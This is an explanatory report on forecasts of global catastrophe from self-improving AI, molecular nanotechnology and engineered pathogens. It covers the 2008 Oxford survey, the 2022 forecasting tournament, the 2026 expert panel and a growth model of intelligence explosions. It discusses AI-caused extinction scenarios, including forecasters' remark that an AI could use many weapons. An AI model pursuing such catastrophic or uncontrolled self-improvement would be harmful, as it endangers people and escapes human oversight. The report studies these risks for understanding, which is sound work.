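# Expert and Public Estimates of Catastrophic Technological Risks: Feasibility, Timelines and Why Some People Discount Them

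## What are these estimates about?

Since the 1990s, researchers have asked scientists, forecasters and ordinary citizens how likely certain technologies are to cause a global catastrophe. Recent forecasting studies usually define such a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. Researchers often ask about artificial intelligence that improves itself, nanotechnology that copies itself, and engineered pathogens. Answers vary widely because people disagree about how dangerous these technologies would be, whether they are possible, and whether they will arrive this century.

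### Where the worries began

The basic argument behind the worry about AI comes from the statistician I. J. Good, as the philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Humans would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yet the paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and Good put its value to the world at an enormous figure, "although the sign is uncertain".

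Researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" for the process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for a dramatic acceleration, in which AI makes years of progress in months or less. The distinction matters because AI already does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion.

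The nanotechnology at issue is much narrower than the word suggests. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that the broad sense of "nanotechnology" takes in carbon nanotubes and scanning microscopes, neither of which lets anyone program the manufacture of large objects. Molecular manufacturing would do that, building things atom by atom with programmable machines. The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reproduce Drexler's description of an "assembler": a factory smaller than a living cell, with conveyor belts inside and a set of arms outside that build copies of the whole machine. Drexler also described what could go wrong. Tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a scenario that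 soon got the name "gray goo". (Drexler has since accepted that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004).)

An engineered pathogen is a disease agent that people have deliberately altered or made. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described the worst case as a virus with high virulence, high mortality and a long latency, so that carriers spread it before they fall ill. He also cited Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, as a form of pest control, and accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed 100% of unvaccinated mice and 50% of vaccinated ones. Their results soon appeared in the open scientific literature.

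Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time, brought the three worries together in a *Wired* magazine essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products can all copy themselves, so that one robot, organism or assembler can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also argued that these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would need no rare materials or large plants, so individuals or small groups could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. The genetic part of the fear took its name from *The White Plague*, a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, creates and releases a plague.

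Viruses, assemblers and AI are only loosely alike. Viruses already copy themselves. Someone would have to design assemblers to do this, and nobody has built one. With AI, Joy had in mind robots that make evolved copies of themselves, while Good's argument requires no copying, only machines that are better than people at designing machines. The three differ enough that a person can easily find one alarming and another absurd.

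### Whether, when and how likely

People tend to confuse three kinds of estimate in this field. A feasibility estimate is a judgement of whether anyone can build the technology at all. A timeline estimate is a judgement of when it will exist, usually given as the year by which it has a 50% chance of existing. A risk estimate is the probability that it causes a stated harm by a stated date.

Good kept feasibility and timing apart. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling below gifted human standards. He argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and that a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. The machine could then learn how it was put together and design its own successor.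 Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, "for what it is worth". The year passed without such a machine, which is evidence against his date but not much evidence about the ceiling. Neither of Good's papers gives a probability of disaster.

Joy's change of mind shows how easily questions of feasibility and timing merge. He had read Drexler in the 1980s and was warning about the ethics of nanotechnology by 1989. Then conversations with physicists persuaded him that it "might not even work", or at least would not work soon, and he turned to writing internet software. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules was now practical. Joy went back to Drexler's book and judged the dangers to be greater than Drexler had. The physicists' doubts were partly about feasibility and partly about timing, and for about a decade Joy treated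 either as reason enough not to worry.

A risk estimate can also be sensible even if the feared event turns out to be impossible. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Joy cites a revised calculation that put the danger at three in a million, and physicists now know that it could not have happened. Bostrom still counts it as a real risk at the time, because probability here means the best estimate from what is known, and nobody could then rule the outcome out. On that view, someone who doubts that assemblers are possible should still give them a small probability, unless they can prove assemblers impossible.

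### How one number can hide opposite beliefs

A risk estimate is a product, whether or not the person giving it does the multiplication. For nanotechnology it might look like this:

chance of a catastrophe by 2100 = chance that the technology arrives by 2100 × chance of serious misuse or an accident, if it arrives × chance that this becomes a catastrophe, if it happens

The "ifs" are essential. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, and without that assumption the multiplication gives the wrong answer. Here are two invented respondents:

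| | Arrives by 2100 | Misuse or accident, if it arrives | Catastrophe, if that happens | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist | 2% | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Engineer | 80% | 5% | 12.5% | 0.5% |

Suppose a physicist thinks molecular assemblers are almost certainly impossible but would be terrifying if they were built, while an engineer expects them to be built and thinks people will manage them well. Both could put the risk of extinction at 0.5%, and a questionnaire that asks only for that figure would record them as agreeing. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported 0.5% as the median estimate for extinction through a nanotechnology accident before 2100. The survey did not cover whether the technology was feasible or when it would arrive.

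If a laboratory builds a working assembler in 2040, the physicist's estimate rises to 25% (50% times 50%), while the engineer's rises only from 0.5% to about 0.6%. Their estimates, which had seemed to agree, now differ by a factor of about forty. The two would probably have wanted different policies even before the breakthrough. The physicist has good reason to fund an early warning that the chemistry works, while the engineer has more reason to care about safety rules for a technology he or she already expects.

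A chemist could also reach the physicist's 2% by being certain that assemblers are possible but giving them only a 2% chance of arriving this century. If the deadline moved from 2100 to 2300, the chemist's estimate might rise a lot, while the physicist's would hardly change. Timing affects even the estimates of people who are sure that a technology will arrive before the deadline, since one that arrives in 2095 leaves only five years for a disaster to happen before 2100.

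The product also depends on which disasters the question includes. Bostrom treated accidents with nanotechnology as a smaller concern than deliberate misuse, because careful engineers could avoid self-replication or make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, while a terrorist would do neither. Respondents asked only about accidents should therefore give a lower number than those asked about nanotechnology in general. Errors in the three probabilities also multiply, so someone who puts each at twice its proper value ends up with eight times the proper risk.

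The main source of disagreement may differ among the three technologies. Estimates of the risk from assemblers depend heavily on how likely assemblers are to be built. Biologists can already alter viruses, so more of the argument about pathogens is over who would misuse that ability and how far an outbreak would spread, although it is also uncertain whether anyone could make Bostrom's worst-case virus. AI falls between the two because the automation of research is well under way, but the intelligence explosion is still a forecast.

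### Reading a group's answers

Researchers usually report a group's answers as a median, and the choice between median and mean matters more here than in most surveys. Suppose nine people estimate the chance that a technology causes a catastrophe by 2100, and they answer 0%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 7%, 10% and 50%. The median is the middle answer, 1%. The mean is 8%, higher than seven of the nine answers. If the most worried person went from 50% to 95%, the mean would rise to 13% and the median would stay at 1%. The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, but it hides the views of the worried minority, who may know something the others don't.

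Percentiles show how widely the answers vary. In this group, the 25th percentile is 0.4% and the 75th is 7%, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of more than seventeen. Reporting only "1%" would make the group appear to agree far more than it does.

A single person can also give percentiles for a date. A forecaster might give a technology a 10% chance of existing by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2150, which makes 2060 that person's median year. Someone who gives it only a 40% chance of ever existing has no median year. If researchers ask for one anyway, such people must invent a date or leave the question blank. If they leave it blank, the group's timeline comes only from those who think the technology is feasible.

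A conditional forecast is a probability that assumes something else happens first. The physicist's 25% and the engineer's 0.6% were both conditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 4% if companies fully automate AI research by 2040 and at 1% if they do not, and thinks there is a 25% chance that they will. The overall estimate should be a quarter of 4% plus three quarters of 1%, or 1.75%. If the same forecaster answers 5% when asked directly for the overall estimate, the answers are inconsistent, because the overall figure has to lie between 1% and 4%. The gap between the two conditional forecasts is not necessarily the effect of automation, because people may also be more reckless in other ways in a world where companies automate research that early.

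Verbal estimates are harder to interpret than any of these numbers. Joy quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which fits a 1% chance of disaster as well as a 49% one. Joy's own forecast that intelligent robots seemed "possible by 2030" gives no idea of the odds. He gave some indication for assemblers, calling the breakthrough to them "quite likely within the next 20 years".

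### Who answers, and what "discounting" means

Researchers put these questions to three main groups. Domain experts work professionally on the technology or its risks. They can include both a virologist and an analyst of biological weapons, who may know little of each other's field. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually without special knowledge of the subject. That record is evidence of good judgement, but nobody has a record of forecasting catastrophes as far ahead as 2100. Members of the public know less about the technology on average, but they would bear the consequences of a catastrophe, and in democracies they vote on what governments do about the risks.

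In this report, discounting a risk means giving it a lower probability or a later date than a comparison group does. The term does not imply complacency, as it did when Joy asked whether the amount of earlier expert writing meant that "we can discount the dangers before us". It is also unrelated to the economic practice of valuing future goods below present ones. The physicist discounts feasibility compared with the engineer, who in turn discounts the danger of a working assembler. Neither discounts the overall risk, because their final figures are the same.

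People who discount an estimate may well be right. Anyone in 1962 who expected Good's machine later than 1978 was discounting by Good's standard, and was correct. But discounting has also been wrong. Good recalled that around 1950, while the first flexible computers were still being built, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible.

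## How do experts rank the three risks side by side?

Few researchers have asked the same people about all three risks. Sandberg and Bostrom did so in 2008, at a conference in Oxford. A larger forecasting tournament in 2022 covered AI and engineered pathogens but left out nanotechnology. The newest study, which surveyed a panel of AI experts, gives separate figures only for AI and for all causes together. AI ranks first or joint first for extinction risk wherever researchers asked about it, but the order of the other two is much less settled.

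### The Oxford conference of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom passed a questionnaire round the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in July 2008 and asked for best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For most disasters, participants gave three probabilities: that it would kill at least a million people, that it would kill at least a billion, and that it would wipe out humanity. These were the medians for the three technologies, with two other risks for comparison:

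| | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |

The ranking depends on the size of the disaster. Respondents thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. The AI medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are identical, which suggests that many respondents thought an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. For pandemics, the two medians differ. Respondents thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but forty times less likely to cause extinction, going by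 the medians.

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. The rows need not add up to that figure, because some categories overlap (Sandberg and Bostrom also asked about all wars together) and medians do not generally sum to the median of the total.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking these estimates "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, which would make the published medians too high. They also suspected that the answers were affected by unpacking bias (giving a higher total when a danger is split into separately named causes) and the availability heuristic (judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind). They do not say how many people answered or what they worked on. The respondents were attending a four-day conference on global catastrophes, so they were probably more worried about them than the average scientist.

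The respondents also disagreed on what to do. Some wanted governments to avoid funding nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people developed them first.

### Ord's estimates and the 2022 tournament

The best-known estimates of the following decade are those of the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pathogens, 0.1% from nuclear war and about 17% from all sources combined. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes outcomes that people could survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, so his estimates should be somewhat higher than estimates of extinction alone.

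Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, thought many people were relying on Ord's numbers even though Ord was not a specialist in every field they covered. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock wanted figures from a large group, so they and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Karger describes the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

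The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, pathogens, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, swaps the two figures, but her write-up also lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if there were only 80.) Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked everyone to revise. In the third stage they merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and Karger thinks they wrote more than five million words. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither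 group changed the other's forecasts much.

The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. A catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of people within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history would count even as a catastrophe, because the Black Death killed perhaps a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

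Paying people for accuracy is straightforward when the answer will be known soon. The organisers set money aside for payments in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. A common one deducts (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, where p is the stated probability. Someone who believes the probability is q expects to lose q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

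Such payments don't work for forecasts about 2100, because many of the participants will be dead by then, and nobody can collect after an extinction. For these questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what others will forecast. Participants first gave their own estimates, unpaid, and then predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. People who predicted other forecasters' answers were as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the events themselves, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. It is unknown whether this holds for events eighty years away. If all the superforecasters are wrong in the same direction, the method rewards anyone who repeats the mistake. The organisers' main results are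 the unpaid estimates, which depend on participants answering honestly.

### What the tournament's forecasters expected

These were the median probabilities by 2100:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
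| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought AI was 38 times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. The gap was much smaller for catastrophe, where they rated nuclear war more likely than either, at 4%. As in 2008, AI looks worse relative to the other risks when the question sets a higher death toll. Forecasters who argued that the risk from AI was high wrote that an AI could use many different weapons and might only need to succeed once. Hadshar reports that sceptics replied that killing people in remote places would be expensive and pointless.

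The expert column is an imperfect ranking because different people estimated different risks. About thirty AI experts supplied the AI figures, and seven biorisk experts supplied the pathogen figures. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. A risk could therefore rank higher because the experts who estimated it are more pessimistic in general.

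In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports that every group in the tournament ranked biological risks below both AI and nuclear war. This seems inconsistent with the specialists' medians, since the biorisk experts put the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1% and the nuclear experts put the risk from nuclear war at about 0.5%. The claim holds for the superforecasters, who all estimated every risk.

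The pathogen figures are also the least reliable in the table. The organisers worried that debating how to kill billions of people with a virus would give useful ideas to anyone who wanted to try it, so they kept these questions out of the main tournament. They asked them instead in short surveys before and after it, without discussion or written reasons. Fourteen biorisk experts answered the first survey and seven answered the second, which is the source of the medians above. Eight of the original fourteen were graduate students. In a reply to a reader, Williams wrote that the group was probably more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference, because the organisers had recruited partly through existential risk organisations.

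Subject to those limits, the pathogen medians show that superforecasters and experts disagreed much more about extinction than about catastrophe. The groups differed by a factor of about four on whether an engineered pandemic would kill a tenth of humanity, and by a factor of a hundred on whether it would kill nearly everyone. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough idea of how often each group expected a catastrophe to become an extinction. For engineered pathogens, the result is about 1% for superforecasters and 33% for experts. For AI, the results are closer, at 18% and 25%.

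Other answers from the biorisk experts are hard to reconcile with their concern. They were asked how many times states or terrorists would kill more than 100,000 people with a biological weapon by 2050, and their median answer was zero. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two sets of questions, or that they were thinking of another cause, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. The second explanation would make the ranking less clear, because the same disaster could count as both an AI risk and a biological one.

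The AI figures depend only partly on whether advanced AI arrives. After the tournament, the organisers asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can cheaply replace human labour) exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, which left the experts' median six times the superforecasters'.

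Participants wanted to spend money on AI risk even though they gave it low probabilities. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. The only exception was in the survey after the tournament, where superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second when asked how to split $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks. Hadshar thinks they may have seen AI as underfunded compared with nuclear risk, which would explain the difference.

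### How much weight the tournament can bear

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 near-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. So far, neither the superforecasters' track record nor the experts' knowledge has proved the greater advantage.

Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, provides weak evidence for the lower estimates. Among the top-scoring fifth of each group, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088% for 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for five AI experts, far below the medians for their full groups. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Many of them know each other and have discussed forecasts for years, so Hadshar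 says their success may reflect familiarity more than judgement.

Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. The organisers recruited applicants partly through their professional networks, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert. According to Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. The table therefore shows what certain people who study AI risk believe, and AI engineers might answer quite differently.

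Most research on forecasting concerns events with a probability between 20% and 80%, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody yet knows how best to ask about very unlikely ones. Members of the public gave far lower figures when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. The gap between 0.01% and 1% may therefore partly reflect how people handle small numbers. The groups did agree where they had some historical evidence, for instance on asteroids and other non-human causes of extinction, which both groups put at about 0.004%.

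### The expert panel of 2026

The same institute began a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025 and plans to continue it into 2028. It started with more than 300 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer the survey. LEAP's experts are a far stronger group on AI than the tournament's, but the organisers did not recruit them for their knowledge of pathogens.

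The ninth round of questions, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, with the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity, in two different worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

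| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about twelve for 2030. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that speed is dangerous because it gives governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the threshold, since some expected smaller accidents to lead to strict safety rules first.

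The typical expert and the typical superforecaster both think a smaller AI disaster is more likely than not by 2050, meaning an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts' median probability was 62%, and the public's was 35%. The superforecasters' was 70%, so they evidently do not give low probabilities to every kind of AI disaster.

The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. If progress is rapid, the experts' median for 2100 is 15%, and the median expert attributes 67% of the total risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. A 2% risk from AI at a 30% share would imply a total of nearly 7%, so the risk from all other causes would be about 5% in both scenarios. This calculation is rough because medians can't be divided exactly this way, but it suggests that AI's share is larger if progress is rapid because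 experts expect the risk from AI to be higher, not because they expect other risks to be lower.

Panellists disagreed about whether AI's share means much. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. The Forecasting Research Institute gives no separate Wave 9 figure for pathogens or nanotechnology.

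### AI rises and nanotechnology drops out

Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI for first place in 2008. The 2022 tournament included no question about them, and "nanobots" appeared only in the written arguments, in a list of things an AI might use to kill people, alongside bioweapons and nuclear weapons. Neither the tournament nor Wave 9 provides a figure for nanotechnology, so they don't show whether experts now consider it less dangerous or researchers just stopped asking about it.

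AI has risen in the ranking, but its estimated probability has not clearly increased. Guests at the 2008 conference gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the tournament's AI experts gave it 3% and its superforecasters 0.38%. For catastrophe, those AI experts gave 12% in 2022, slightly more than even the 2026 panel's estimate assuming rapid progress. Because different people answered different questions, these figures are poor evidence that estimates have fallen, but they also don't support the idea that experts have steadily raised them.

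The ratio between the risk estimates for AI and engineered pathogens varies less than the estimates themselves. The estimate for AI was 2.5 times the estimate for an engineered pandemic in 2008, and about three times in both Ord's estimates and the tournament experts' median estimates of extinction risk. The superforecasters are the exception, with a ratio of 38.

The ranking of nuclear war is less consistent. Ord thought engineered pathogens were about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, but Ord rated the risk from AI a hundred times as high as the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters rated it about five times as high.

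## Do AI researchers expect AI to improve itself, and how soon?

Few of the AI researchers surveyed or interviewed rule out AI that builds better AI, but they disagree about when the process would start and whether it would speed up or gradually stop. Predicted dates depend heavily on the milestone. The typical researcher in 2023 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, while some forecasters now expect machines to take over AI research in 2027.

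### Dates for human-level AI

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first widely cited survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people, and 170 answered. Some had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on general AI, some belonged to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The survey asked when machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The most cited authors put the 50% date at 2050.

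Respondents also estimated the chance that, once human-level AI existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimate was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. The most cited authors gave 5% and 50%. Most respondents therefore expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI eventually, but few expected the sudden jump that Good had described.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* continues the longest series of such surveys, which began in 2016. The surveys cover people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, of whom 352 answered in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. They ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom had used the same term for a much lower standard. The year by which respondents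 gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The last two surveys were little more than a year apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. Respondents in 2023 also gave a 10% chance that HLMI would exist by 2027. These dates are sensitive to wording, since the same researchers put the full automation of every occupation at 2116.

AI Impacts also asked respondents to judge a version of Good's argument, in which AI does nearly all research and development and the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 29% of respondents thought the argument was probably right, 21% gave it an even chance and 50% thought it was probably wrong. By 2022 the median answer was an even chance. Most respondents work on ordinary problems in machine learning, so their answers are better evidence of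 what the profession thinks than the views of people who study self-improvement. But they were judging only the argument, so someone could accept it and still expect no AI capable of this work before 2100.

The 1,580 researchers in the newer survey seem to have moved further in the same direction. AI Impacts summarises their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

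### What 25 researchers told their interviewers

A date on a questionnaire doesn't show the reasoning behind it, so Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 and spoke to the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Seven of the 25 had written about self-improvement or automated research, eight came from workshops on related subjects, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations.

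Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They usually worried more about its wider effects than about the automation itself. Eighteen thought it would amplify other dangers, and seventeen feared that society would fail to keep up. Field later wrote in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) that researchers at the top companies worry about automating "one job above all others: their own".

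That level of concern is not typical of the profession. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. But in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A researcher can believe that and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

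Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, though elsewhere the paper reports that all but one accepted the possibility. Doubts about explosive growth appear in 16 of the transcripts. Many researchers evidently expect AI to improve AI without causing explosive growth. One company researcher said that self-improvement is gradual, but that people treat it as something that "one day somebody will try" and get working.

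Seventeen interviewees described a similar progression. AI would first become very good at writing code, which would make human researchers faster. It would then take over whole pieces of research while people decided the direction, and finally run the entire cycle of ideas, experiments and conclusions by itself. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from the first stage to the last through steady improvement. Academics more often thought that this would require a conceptual breakthrough.

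They saw research taste as the main obstacle. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and both optimists and sceptics often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that a few research ideas are worth far more than all the rest, and that language models tend to learn what is typical rather than exceptional. Two others thought generating ideas was easy and the difficulty was recognising the good ones.

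Anthropic has since compared the choices that Claude, its AI model, and human researchers made at decision points in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version called Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This weakens the claim that AI has no taste, but it doesn't settle the student's point, because choosing a sensible next step is much easier than inventing a new approach to the whole field.

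One researcher gave the interviewers a more specific milestone, a 40-hour "time horizon". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses this term for the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take people. The horizon in 2025 was an hour or two, and the researcher thought reaching 40 hours might need "another five doublings". Anthropic reported a 40-hour horizon for Mythos Preview the following spring, though based on its own tests.

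The counts from these interviews are approximate. Field sorted the themes alone, without a second reader to check the results, and Claude grouped the interviewees, for example by how seriously they took the risk. The interviews probably also underrepresent people who refuse to discuss an intelligence explosion.

### When self-improvement becomes an explosion

Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), counts even an AI that edits its own files as recursive self-improvement, but an intelligence explosion requires more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets the threshold at a feedback loop that would keep accelerating AI progress even if companies added no more computing power or human researchers.

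Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, explain how a loop of AI self-improvement would work. AI systems do research that produces better software. The same computers can then run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, which produce still better software. Better hardware can also contribute to the loop, but new factories take years to build, whereas a company can start using an improved AI almost at once.

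AI could do the work of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI models use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day. At that rate, the models could do the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. Leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models, which may be too optimistic.

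A large workforce doesn't guarantee acceleration, because research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries. Economists describe the balance with a number called the returns to research effort, or r, which here is the number of times software quality eventually doubles for each doubling of the research workforce. In ordinary research, better results don't add researchers, but once AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software also doubles the workforce. If r is 1.4, each doubling of the workforce then leads to 1.4 further doublings, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling leads to only 0.7 of another, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate.

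The model behind this is short. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed of improvement. The exponent λ captures how much extra researchers add, and β captures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. After full automation, labour is proportional to software quality (E = kA), so the growth rate of A becomes

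(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Since r is defined as λ/β, that is the same as saying that r is greater than 1.

Chan and colleagues take their numbers from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. The averages were 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. For progress to become ten times faster, the software has to double about 8.5 times, which makes it roughly 360 times better. At today's pace, software improvements double the efficiency of training in about 4.5 months. Nine doublings, each taking 76% as long as the one before, would then take

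4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

So about a year and a half after full automation, AI would make a year's worth of today's progress in five weeks.

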